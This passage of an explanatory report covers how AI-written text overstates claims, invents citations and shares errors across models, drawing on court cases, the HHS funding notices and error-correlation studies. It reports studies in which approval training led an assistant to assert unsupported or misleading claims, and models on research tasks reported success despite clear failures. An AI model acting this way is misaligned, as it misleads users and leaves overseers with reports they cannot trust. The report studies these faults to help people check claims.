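One explanation is that a short text has to leave something out, and limits are easy to cut because the sentence reads just as well without "over 75" or "for six months". In the EBU study, 23% of Copilot's answers had significant problems with missing context, compared with about 10% for each of the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers.

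Lack of space can't explain all of the smoothing, however. Singha Roy and colleagues found that QUEST, an open research system, used only about ten documents per report and still smoothed more than half of its main conclusions. Gemini cited many more documents and wrote the longest reports, yet did worst. Within any one system, neither the number of documents nor the length of a claim predicted smoothing well.

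A system may also cite documents it has barely looked at. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues report that engaging with full documents can reduce smoothing. But Luna had one of the lowest rates of smoothing, so failing to open cited pages doesn't explain why other systems did worse.

Some of the overstatement is already in the source. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion. A model that sees only the abstract could summarise it faithfully and still overstate the study. The ratings come from only one model, but they are a good reason for the checker to read past the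 abstract.

Training models on people's approval may also matter. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a precise one full of limits. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why models in four attempts at autonomous research consistently reported success despite clear failures, and why Claude Code would describe its work as "the first ever paper" in a field. Both explanations are conjectures, since neither study compared a model before and after such training.

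In a simulated shop, Liang and colleagues compared an assistant's claims with the information it had. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, and the researchers controlled the assistant's information about the cheapest one. Before training on approval, an assistant based on the small model Llama-3-8b claimed 21% of the time that the product had the feature when its information didn't cover it. After training, it did so 85% of the time. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 12% to 68%. More than 80% of answers after training received the top satisfaction rating.

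The assistant doesn't seem to have become confused about the products. The researchers estimated its "belief" in a statement from the probability it gave to the statement being true in a multiple-choice question. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the assistant asserted the statement. An index near 1 means that its assertions had little to do with its estimated beliefs. Training raised the index by about 0.29, so the assistant had mainly become less inclined to report what it "believed". The index measures indifference to truth and not dishonesty. An assistant that always asserted the opposite of its beliefs would score 0, like a perfectly honest one.

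These experiments show that training on approval can produce misleading claims, but not how much it does so in current products. The models were small and old, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction. The effect also varied greatly by setting. Liang and colleagues report that after training, "paltering", their term for literally true statements that mislead, rose by 57.8% in the shop but only 7.9% across a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

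The person who writes the prompt can cause the same faults without meaning to. An official who asks for "a short, confident summary" is in effect asking the model to drop the limits on a claim, because including them makes a summary longer and more cautious. Liang and colleagues gave models a conflict of interest by telling them to serve both a customer and an institution with its own interests. All four kinds of misleading language they studied became more common, and claims without evidence rose by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

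Asking for accuracy doesn't reliably help. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number of broad conclusions in summaries of the 100 medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compare the increase to the effect of telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this explanation. Newer models may well respond better.

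### Why someone might prefer these faults to a lie

Someone who does mean to mislead has a good reason to avoid outright lies. If the ministry invented a second trial, the checker could ask for the report, and the ministry couldn't produce one. The three rewrites are much easier to defend. The first writer can point out that 5 is a fifth of 25 and that people over 75 are older people. The second can plead lack of space, and the third can say that "can" was meant in its weakest sense.

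True statements can also mislead as effectively as unsupported ones. In the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value evaluators got from their purchases. Before training on approval, paltering (misleading with true statements) and unsupported claims did similar harm. Afterwards, paltering reduced that value by 0.89 points on the researchers' scale, and unsupported claims reduced it by 0.53. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that individually true fragments of information could lead AI models to false conclusions, with success rates of up to 74.4%. The study tested models, not people, so this figure doesn't estimate how easily human readers would be fooled.

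Innocent errors by models also make deception harder to detect. Suppose that one leaflet in ten comes from someone who means to mislead, and that such people omit an inconvenient age limit 90% of the time. If honest writers omitted it only 15% of the time, its absence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.15 = 6, raising the probability of bad intent from 10% to 40%. If honest writers use a model that omits the limit half the time, the ratio is only 1.8, and the probability rises to about 17%. These rates are invented, but they show why a missing limit on its own is poor evidence of bad faith. It is only slightly better evidence if the omission strengthens the claim, since models' innocent errors usually do that too.

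The checker can sometimes learn more from which facts are missing. Lack of space is a less likely explanation if a summary leaves out the funder but keeps the trial's start date and the number of clinics. She can also test the excuse that the model caused the omission. If she gives it the consultants' summary and the official's original request twenty times, and it keeps the age limit nineteen times, it probably wasn't the cause, provided the company hasn't changed the model since.

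She can also ask the ministry official whether the trial included anyone under 75. If he says no, he has disclosed the age limit that the original claim left out. If he says yes, he has made a specific claim that the trial report contradicts.

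## Checking references and institutional approval

Someone checking a claim can compare it with its source only if she can find the source. Often she has just a footnote that should lead to it and the names of a few respectable institutions. Those names suggest, perhaps wrongly, that somebody has already looked up the source.

### How approval attaches to unchecked text

Suppose the official asks the model for "supporting evidence" and it adds a reference to a second trial, which doesn't exist. He assumes the reference came from the consultants' report. A medical adviser reads the leaflet to make sure it won't harm anyone, and assumes the official has dealt with the references. The communications office corrects the spelling. A patients' charity then adds its logo because the ministry has approved the text. None of the four has looked for the trial.

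Suppose anyone who looked up the reference would have an 80% chance of realising it was invented. A reader who assumes that all four approvers looked it up independently would put its chance of going undetected at 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. But if each approver has only a one in ten chance of looking it up, each has an 8% chance of catching it, and it goes undetected with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%. A fifth approval of the same kind would lower that only to 66%, and could do harm if it made the first four approvers less careful.

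These approvals can all be genuine. The adviser did consider the medical advice, but a reader can't tell that from a name on the back cover. A stamp on a court filing normally shows only that the clerk's office received it, and peer reviewers usually judge a paper's methods and argument without looking up every source it cites.

### The order of the checks

A checker with limited time can ask four questions, starting with the cheapest:

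1. Does the reference exist?
2. Does it say what the author says it does?
3. Does it support the author's conclusion?
4. What did the approving body examine?

Checking whether a reference exists usually takes a few minutes. The checker should search for the title, the authors and the journal separately, because an invented reference may combine real authors with a real journal that never published them. If she can't find the exact reference, she should look for a near match before calling it invented. A wrong year or journal may be an ordinary slip, and she will also need the real article for the next question.

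A search can also make a fictitious case look real to someone who stops at the first result. When a judge writes about a fictitious case, its name and number enter the legal databases as part of the judgment. An editor's note on a Tennessee decision from November 2025 explains that the invalid citations remain because they are part of the official record, and that the publisher has removed any links from them.

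The next two questions, whether a reference contains the claim attributed to it and whether it supports the conclusion, are easy to confuse. In the leaflet's chain, the trial exists, but it doesn't show that monitoring keeps patients in general out of hospital. Suppose instead that the ministry reported the trial accurately and then recommended devices for everyone over 50. Its description of the trial would be correct, but the trial still wouldn't support the recommendation. A lawyer can make the same mistake by accurately quoting a repealed law.

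To answer the last question, the checker asks each approving body what material it had and what it was asked to judge. A good answer would be "Our adviser read the trial report and compared it with page two of the leaflet," which she can confirm with the adviser, rather than just "We reviewed the leaflet."

### The court record

The best public record of false references comes from the courts, because judges who find them often say so in writing. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of these decisions. To be included, a decision must find or imply that somebody relied on material invented by generative AI, and must discuss the use of AI more than in passing. An opponent's allegation alone normally isn't enough, though Charlotin does include some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. He doesn't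 try to record every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

The database has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 cases in May 2025. By April 2026 the total was 1,352. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

Vaquill warns against reading the total of 2,184 as the number of times courts have punished lawyers. Among the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and only 587 involve a lawyer. The database marks 116 of those 587 as leading to a professional sanction, and many of the others record a warning or an order to explain. A claim that courts have punished lawyers 2,184 times would cite a real source and copy its total correctly, but it would misstate what the total counts.

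The American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. This increase doesn't show that lawyers' use of AI has become more error-prone, because many more of them now use it, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. We can't calculate an error rate from the database because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written text or how many false citations went unnoticed.

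People still cite a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues for hallucination rates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* gives its result as 17% to 33% for legal research systems that look up documents before they answer. These figures are out of date because the tools have changed a great deal, but the risk remains even when trusted legal companies sponsor the tools, as the appeals court said in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026. In that case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool sold by the owner of the legal database Westlaw. One case doesn't show how often such tools fail today, but it is a good reason not to accept a tool's name as evidence that someone checked the references.

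Starting from real sources does not help much either. In a Kentucky case, a lawyer said he had researched the relevant cases first and then asked ChatGPT to highlight the favourable arguments in them. The result contained three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones, according to Charlotin. Documents meant to verify references also need checking. In an Indiana case, the court allowed a man representing himself to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more fabrications.

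Language models can invent evidence as well as references. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that a lawyer appealing a murder conviction in New Mexico submitted a brief with witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. Checking only the legal citations would have missed this. The author of a document with invented material may also be someone whose approval everyone else relies on, such as a judge. Charlotin's database includes an order that Colombia's Supreme Court quashed in November 2025, in which a judge had apparently used AI and attributed false quotations to earlier cases.

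### Why a false citation does not prove AI use

Invented citations are so closely associated with language models that people easily take them as proof that one was used. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted that the cases didn't exist and that she hadn't checked enough, but she couldn't explain how they got into the brief. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. The court removed the citations and the accompanying arguments, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It didn't decide where the citations came from, and didn't need to, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

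According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a tracker of AI failures run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented incidents. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but gave generative AI as the system involved. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. They also describe an automated check that must find an exact quotation in the source. This check can confirm that the source contains the quoted words, but not that it supports the label applied to it. Newsroom America could not establish whether a program or an editor had made the mistake.

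The lawyer's denial doesn't settle the matter either. In February 2026, a justice of the same court asked an Omaha lawyer, Greg Lake, whether he had used AI in a divorce appeal full of false citations. He said no. According to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*, he admitted it days later and called his lack of candour a "grave error of judgment". In *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck his brief, dismissed his client's appeal and referred him for discipline. Other lawyers have presumably told the truth, and the two denials alone don't show whether the lawyer in *Smith* did. Her statement was also only about writing the section, so it would be true even if she had unknowingly copied the citations from somebody else's AI-written document.

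An invented citation can still be strong evidence that a lawyer used AI. Suppose that lawyers use AI for 30% of briefs, and that invented cases appear in 2% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Of every 10,000 briefs, 60 written with AI and 7 written without it would contain invented cases. If a brief contains one, the chance that AI was involved is then 60/67, or about 90%. With these made-up rates, invented cases are 20 times as common in briefs written with AI, yet somebody who always blamed AI would be wrong about one time in ten. The checker rarely needs to take that risk, because the brief lacks support in either case and she can say so without explaining how it was written.

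### The health department's seven articles

The United States Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress reserved three quarters of the money for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest for developing and testing new ones. In June 2026, HHS published funding notices that required both kinds of programme to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how the healthy body works. HHS acknowledged in the notices that the country had almost no standards for teaching it, and cited seven articles on the subject.

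Two counties, a branch of Planned Parenthood and a sex-education group sued in July. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked for the seven articles. Two appeared to be completely made up. Three were not in the journals named, though other journals had published articles with similar titles. Nobody challenged the remaining two.

The real articles HHS cited gave its claims little support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes two. HHS cited one on "adolescent sexual decision-making", but it was a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. HHS cited the other for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but it was a review of fertility-tracking methods of family planning. Even if HHS had only got the journals wrong, correcting them would not have made these articles support its claims. Crosscheck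 wrongly sums up five of the footnotes as "not real", though its own list shows that three probably pointed to real articles.

In an opinion dated 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) found that the notices referred to studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He suspected AI use but did not make a finding that it had occurred. His decision didn't depend on it, because an agency that can't support its policy has the same problem whether a person or an AI wrote the footnotes.

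The footnotes were also only part of the case against the policy. Cooper thought that several of its terms were too vague to follow, that HHS had offered no evidence for insisting on abstinence everywhere, and that it had changed course without explaining why. He was deciding only whether the plaintiffs were likely to win. The government had argued that an emergency hearing left no room for a full discussion of the merits, so Talmor's findings went largely unchallenged. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) temporarily stopped HHS from carrying out the policy but did not restore the grants HHS had already ended. By 16 September, the last date in Georgetown Law's list of filings, there was no final ruling.

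Reports of the decision overstated it, much as the summaries overstated the trial. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) is wrong in two ways, because Cooper had not found that HHS used AI and his order doesn't mention AI. Vohnoutka (2026), in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, was more careful, writing of "signs" of AI use. But the article attributes the count of two invented and three misplaced articles to Cooper, who was quoting the plaintiffs' lawyer. The count may well be right, but readers should know that it came from one side of the lawsuit.

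Crosscheck points out that the false references appeared exactly where the law required evidence and HHS had none. This might be a sign of intent, but we would also expect it if an honest official had asked a model for studies on a subject with hardly any, since a model is presumably more likely to invent references when few real ones exist.

The notices' official status mattered more to applicants than the quality of their footnotes, because a county that wanted the money had to plan for body literacy whether or not anyone had shown that it worked. The department had run into similar trouble before. Vohnoutka recounts that The Washington Post examined the 522 footnotes in a 2025 report on children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. At least 21 links were dead, and the report cited several studies that did not exist.

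### Consultants and scientists

The consultancy Deloitte wrote a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid about 1.6 million Canadian dollars for it. In November 2025 The Independent, a news site in the province, reported that the plan cited research papers that didn't exist and credited real researchers with work they hadn't done. Deloitte admitted using AI to support a small number of citations but said it had not used AI to write the report. It promised to correct those citations and stood by its recommendations.

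Deloitte may be right that the recommendations survive. If someone wrote the conclusions first and then had a model find references for them, the conclusions never depended on the references. But then the footnotes misled readers about the basis for the conclusions, and replacing them with real papers wouldn't reveal the actual basis. A month later, an American judge considered something similar in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill, the lawyers had deleted their invented cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported, and the judge called this a cover-up rather than a correction. That seems too harsh for a consultant with other evidence for its advice, though the consultant should have to show that evidence.

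Peer review doesn't reliably catch invented references either. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported that it had confirmed about 100 invented references in the 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They appeared in roughly 50 papers, or about 1%. GPTZero gains customers from such findings, but others can check them by looking up the references. The conference's organisers pointed out that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's own results. A new experiment can still be sound if a reference in the paper's introduction is false, but a leaflet or policy based only on its references has no other evidence to support it.

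### Real sources, wrongly described

All these counts mainly cover references that don't exist, which are the easiest false references to catch because anybody with a search engine can check whether an article exists. A misdescribed article has a real title, real authors and a working link, so to catch the error somebody has to read the article and know enough to see that it doesn't say what the citing author claims.

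Suppose a set of documents contains 100 invented references and 200 misdescribed ones, and readers catch 80% of the invented references but only 10% of the misdescribed ones. They would report 80 invented references and 20 misdescribed ones, missing 180 of the latter. Invention would then appear four times as common as misdescription, even though misdescription is twice as common.

Charlotin's database distinguishes fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented real material, which gives some idea of how misdescribed sources come to light. Of 50 entries from the first half of November 2025, 39 involve fabrication and 21 involve misrepresentation. Of those 21, 16 also involve fabrication, and only two involve misrepresentation alone. One explanation is that judges who find an invented case become suspicious enough to read the real ones. In a British immigration case, for instance,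 the tribunal identified one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. If that explanation is right, most filings that misdescribe their sources without inventing any will go undetected.

Another possible explanation for the figures is that careless writers tend to make both mistakes. The database also over-represents the faults that judges most readily attribute to AI, and people misdescribed cases long before language models existed. All of this probably affects the figures. To estimate how much misdescription there is, somebody would have to read a random sample of filings in full. In courts, at least, the opposing side has a reason to do some of that reading.

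A checker who can't read every source should start with the references that the main conclusion depends on, then pick others at random. If 4 of a report's 40 references misdescribe their sources, reading 5 random ones gives her a 43% chance of finding at least one of these errors, and reading 10 gives her a 70% chance, assuming she recognises an error when she reads the source. Confirming that all 40 sources exist would be quicker, but it wouldn't reveal any of these errors.

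## Counting independent sources

A checker who can't read all of a report's references may look for other publications that say the same thing. Suppose she finds five that say home monitoring keeps heart patients of every age out of hospital: the ministry's leaflet, a council website, a local news story, a charity's newsletter and a chatbot's answer. Their agreement supports the claim only to the extent that they would have said something different if it were false. A reporter who had studied the evidence probably would have, but one who copied the leaflet would have written the same thing either way, so his story adds no evidence beyond the leaflet.

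### What five agreeing sources are worth

Suppose the checker initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1:9. Each source would support the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. If the sources are independent, she can multiply their ratios. Five sources give 4⁵ = 1,024, so the odds become 1,024:9 and the probability about 99%. "Independent" here means that if she already knew whether the claim was true, hearing from one source wouldn't help her predict what the others would say.

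If all five sources repeat one generated text, the likelihood ratio of 4 counts only once. The odds are then 4:9, so the claim's probability rises to about 31%.

Dependence can also be partial. If the news story and the newsletter copied the leaflet, but the council and the chatbot each used separate evidence, the checker has three independent sources. The combined likelihood ratio is then 4³ = 64, which raises the claim's probability to about 88%.

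Often she won't know who copied whom. Suppose she thinks there is only a 10% chance that all five share one origin, and that otherwise they are independent. The probability that all five support the claim is then

- if it is true: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.375
- if it is false: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.020

The ratio is about 18, which raises the claim's probability to 67%. A slight suspicion of copying has lowered her confidence by 32 percentage points. Finding fifty unanimous sources would lower it further, to about 31%. Independent sources that each support a true claim 80% of the time would almost never all agree, so unanimity would itself suggest copying.

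### One author with many names

An author can make one source look like several by inventing people. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, complained that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts in two months, none of whom existed. According to the full post on Techdirt's *Hallucinations* page, the site published a story quoting a fictitious EFF executive director after EFF tried to contact it.

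The articles covered subjects from police cameras to a son missing in Japan, so the invented experts weren't all supporting one claim. But each article, however it was produced, appeared to have two sources, a reporter and an outside expert, when it had at most one. EFF links such stories to cheap AI-generated news but doesn't establish how News-USA Today produced its articles.

A checker can use a staff list to catch an invented expert, but not an invented quotation from a real one. In September 2025, EFF reported that the outlet WebProNews had quoted EFF staff member Eva Galperin on a data breach, although she had never spoken to the outlet or given anyone that quotation. A checker would have to ask the person quoted or look for the original statement to catch this.

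Invented support can also reach public bodies. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, a number its spokesperson called unusually high, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", had generated those comments.

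The agency's staff then contacted a sample of the supposed authors, and at least three said they hadn't written to it or knew nothing of the message. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) reports this while presenting the case of campaigners who want an investigation. Without the sample size, these denials can't show how many comments were false. Planning Magazine is more cautious about the software, writing that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. The 7–5 vote doesn't show that the comments decided the matter, because board members may have had other reasons.

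Even genuine comments need careful counting. If 20,000 residents had each decided to send the same form letter, the board could fairly count 20,000 opponents but only one argument, such as one about the cost of new heaters. Letters sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them wouldn't count as opposition.

### Many people with the same model

Honest sources can stop being independent if they consult the same model. If the council, the reporter and the charity all ask one chatbot about home monitoring, a single error can reach all three. Using different chatbots should help only if the chatbots make different mistakes.

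Two accurate models would agree on correct answers even if they had nothing in common, so that agreement is weak evidence about whether they are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

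Random picking is a low bar, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers a rough comparison with people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes they were worth with a formula from survey statistics:

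effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Human panels scored about twice as high. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

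With the same correlation, five models would count as about two votes. If the checker's five sources were such models, she might apply the likelihood ratio of 4 only twice and put the claim's probability at 64%. This is only a rule of thumb, because the formula wasn't designed for multiplying likelihood ratios.

Checking one model's answer with another has the same weakness. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

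p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.39 between their errors raises this sixfold, to about 3%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study 15 models. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but half of all the statements tested were false, because the tests paired each true statement with a false opposite.

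A model's family is a poor guide to whether it will give a useful second opinion, although people often recommend choosing models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family and from different families, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. In one version of the test, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. In another version, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

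The tests also suggest a check that needs no expert knowledge. The checker can ask each model separately whether monitoring reduces deaths and whether it doesn't. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and if both models accept both, they share an error. But two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one will pass.

Asking many more models may add less than the correlations between pairs would lead one to expect. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about twice the rate predicted from those correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and models that fail the same problem may give different wrong answers. When they do, a reader who compares the answers can at least see that some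 are wrong.

A model's confidence may not reveal the errors it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared, but it covered only 46 questions, so the result is only suggestive.

Different models can even invent the same name. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined model-written code in the programming language Rust that used nonexistent components. It found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. Two people who consult different models may therefore get the same fictitious name, and each may take the other's answer as confirmation.

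The evidence is mixed. *HalluScore* (2026) found that stronger models such as GPT-5 had more distinctive patterns of false answers, perhaps partly because they gave fewer of them. Models that agree on an answer marked wrong are also sometimes right. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer, marked wrong, on each of seven test questions. For six of the seven, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. If several models contradict the ministry in the same way, the checker shouldn't dismiss them just because they may share errors.

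### When generated text comes back as a source

A claim can also end up as evidence for itself. Suppose a reporter repeats the leaflet's claim in a news story. Later, an official updating the leaflet asks a chatbot for evidence, the chatbot finds the story through a web search, and the new edition cites it. Each citation is real and accurate, but the ministry's source for the claim is its own earlier sentence, which a model wrote.

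Courts have already created part of such a loop, since judgments that discuss invented cases put the names of those cases into legal databases. The invented EFF experts could enter a loop too, because a chatbot that retrieved a News-USA Today article might report that "an EFF expert said" something. A reader would then find the same nonexistent expert in both the article and the chatbot's answer.

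It is harder to show that generated pages are already making chatbots less accurate. *AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports a study of ten leading chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news. The share of answers containing false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Circular sourcing could have contributed, but pages written by human propagandists could have had the same effect, and the percentages don't show where the false claims came from. To demonstrate a loop, an investigator would have to find the page behind an answer and establish that a model wrote it.

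### What outside review can do

Such loops last only until someone outside them corrects the claim. Gutiérrez's model of discursive networks, introduced in 2025 and revised in November 2026, assigns a rate to each of four processes: drift from truth (p), self-repair (q), fabrication of new falsehoods (λ), and detection and correction by outsiders (d).

The share of statements that are false, f, stops changing when falsehoods appear as fast as they disappear:

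(p + λ)(1 − f) = (q + d)f, so f = (p + λ) / (p + λ + q + d).

Gutiérrez illustrates this with p = 0.02, q = 0.05 and λ = 0.055. Without outside review, the false share settles at 0.075/0.125 = 60%. One outside checker with d = 0.19 reduces it to about 24%. The July 2025 version of the paper gave 29% instead, using equations that the revision corrected.

The benefit also depends on which statements the outsider reviews. If she reviews a random half each round, d falls to 0.095 and the false share settles at about 34%. If she always skips the same half, that half stays at 60% false while the other falls to 24%, leaving about 42% false overall. A ministry that can't review every leaflet should therefore pick which ones to review at random instead of always exempting the same department.

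With the illustrative values, a small chance of review is enough to make true statements the majority. This happens once q + d exceeds p + λ, which requires d to exceed 0.025. If λ were 0.30, d would have to exceed 0.27. Nobody has measured these rates for a real network, and Gutiérrez says the values are not estimates. Outside review helps under the model's assumptions, but the model doesn't show how much review a real network needs.

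Some of those assumptions favor the reviewers. In the model, reviewers turn false statements into true ones and never make a true one false. The rates also stay constant, so reviewers don't tire and fabricators don't learn to avoid them. Adding reviewers helps most if each works independently. With nine participants, the share of false statements falls below 5%, but only in a version of the model where correction happens continuously and the rates can add up without limit. In a version that proceeds in rounds, about 7% of statements are false even when correction is certain, because participants keep producing new falsehoods.

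The revised paper also deals directly with errors that all the checkers miss. Suppose a share α of claims is false, and a share c of those lies in a blind spot common to every checker. Each of m checkers independently catches a share s of the remaining errors, and everything they catch gets fixed. The share of claims still false is then

α[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵐ].

Suppose 20% of claims are false, a quarter of those fall in a blind spot that all the checkers share, and each checker catches half of the rest. One checker then leaves 12.5% of all claims false and undetected. Five checkers leave about 5.5%, and no number of checkers can get below 5%. At that point the ministry would gain more from one person who reads the trial report than from a sixth model trained on similar text.

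### Tracing copies to a common origin

To count her independent sources, the checker asks each publisher where it got the claim and follows the trails back. If two trails meet, the evidence they share counts once. Dates help show which page couldn't have copied which, but the earliest page she finds may not be the original, since publishers edit and delete pages. A source deserves separate weight if it includes something its author could have learned only from separate evidence, such as admission figures from another hospital.

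When publishers won't answer, shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Anyone who read the trial would write that it had 1,200 patients, so finding that number in two places is weak evidence of copying. But suppose the council website and the newsletter both give 1,500. If the newsletter copied the website, it would probably repeat the mistake, say 90% of the time. If its author worked separately, the chance of the same mistake might be 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90 in favour of copying.

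Language models weaken this test. If both authors asked similar chatbots, the chance that they would make the same mistake without copying might be 30%, which would lower the ratio to 3. The shared error is still a good reason not to count them as two independent sources, but it no longer shows that one publisher copied the claim from the other. Shared errors can also reveal links between models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

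Shared wording is weaker evidence than a shared mistake, because it often has an innocent explanation. Doctors use standard descriptions of heart failure, newspapers print the same agency report, and campaigners sign form letters they agree with. If two hospitals ran separate trials and asked the same chatbot to write the summaries, the texts might be nearly identical even though the evidence was independent. Conversely, a model can reword one unsupported sentence in fifty ways, and a search for matching phrases would find nothing.

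## Comparing channels of AI-mediated communication

The channel, or setting in which text reaches readers, affects how much trust a sentence deserves before anyone has examined it. An unsupported sentence about home monitoring might reach the checker in a lawyer's brief, a local newspaper or a chatbot's answer. The lawyer's opponent gains by exposing it, and the newspaper's readers may write in to complain. The chatbot's answer may have only one reader, who never looks into it.

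*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which a computer system "operates on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". The system may correct one spelling mistake or write the whole message. Cases also differ in the medium, the system's goal, how closely the sender supervises the system, and whether it helps the sender or the receiver.

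Their definition excludes assistants such as Siri and Alexa because they don't represent another person. For the same reason, it would exclude most chatbot answers, and it doesn't fit messages between two programs well. They also exclude systems that only rank or filter other people's messages, because including them would make the field too large to study. A checker needs a wider definition, since the patient may have read about home monitoring in any of these places. Here the term covers any communication in which a computer system writes, changes or selects messages on behalf of a person or organisation. For example, Google's search summaries are included because Google publishes them.

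### Eight channels and seven questions

The table compares the channels on the same seven questions. Its rows are ordered by how likely a false statement seems to mislead people and stay uncorrected, with the most likely first. The ranking is this report's own judgement, as are any answers not taken from a study. "Thin" marks rows that rest on a few known cases or on general reasoning.

| Channel | Can readers see that AI wrote it? | Distance from source | Who signs | Cost of checking | Who has a motive to check | Penalty | Reach | Evidence |
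|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbot answers and search summaries | Usually, if they notice the label | One step when it links its sources | A company runs the system, but nobody signs the sentence | Minutes, if there are links | The reader, weakly | Rarely any for one answer | Billions | Good on search, weaker on chatbots |
| 2. Messages between AI agents | People may never see them | Possibly many steps | Often nobody | High without good records | Whoever set up the agents | None for the agent | Unknown | Thin |
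| 3. Public consultations | Rarely | Often no source given | A named resident, who may not know | One call or email per comment | The losing side | Unclear | A few officials, then everyone the rule affects | Thin |
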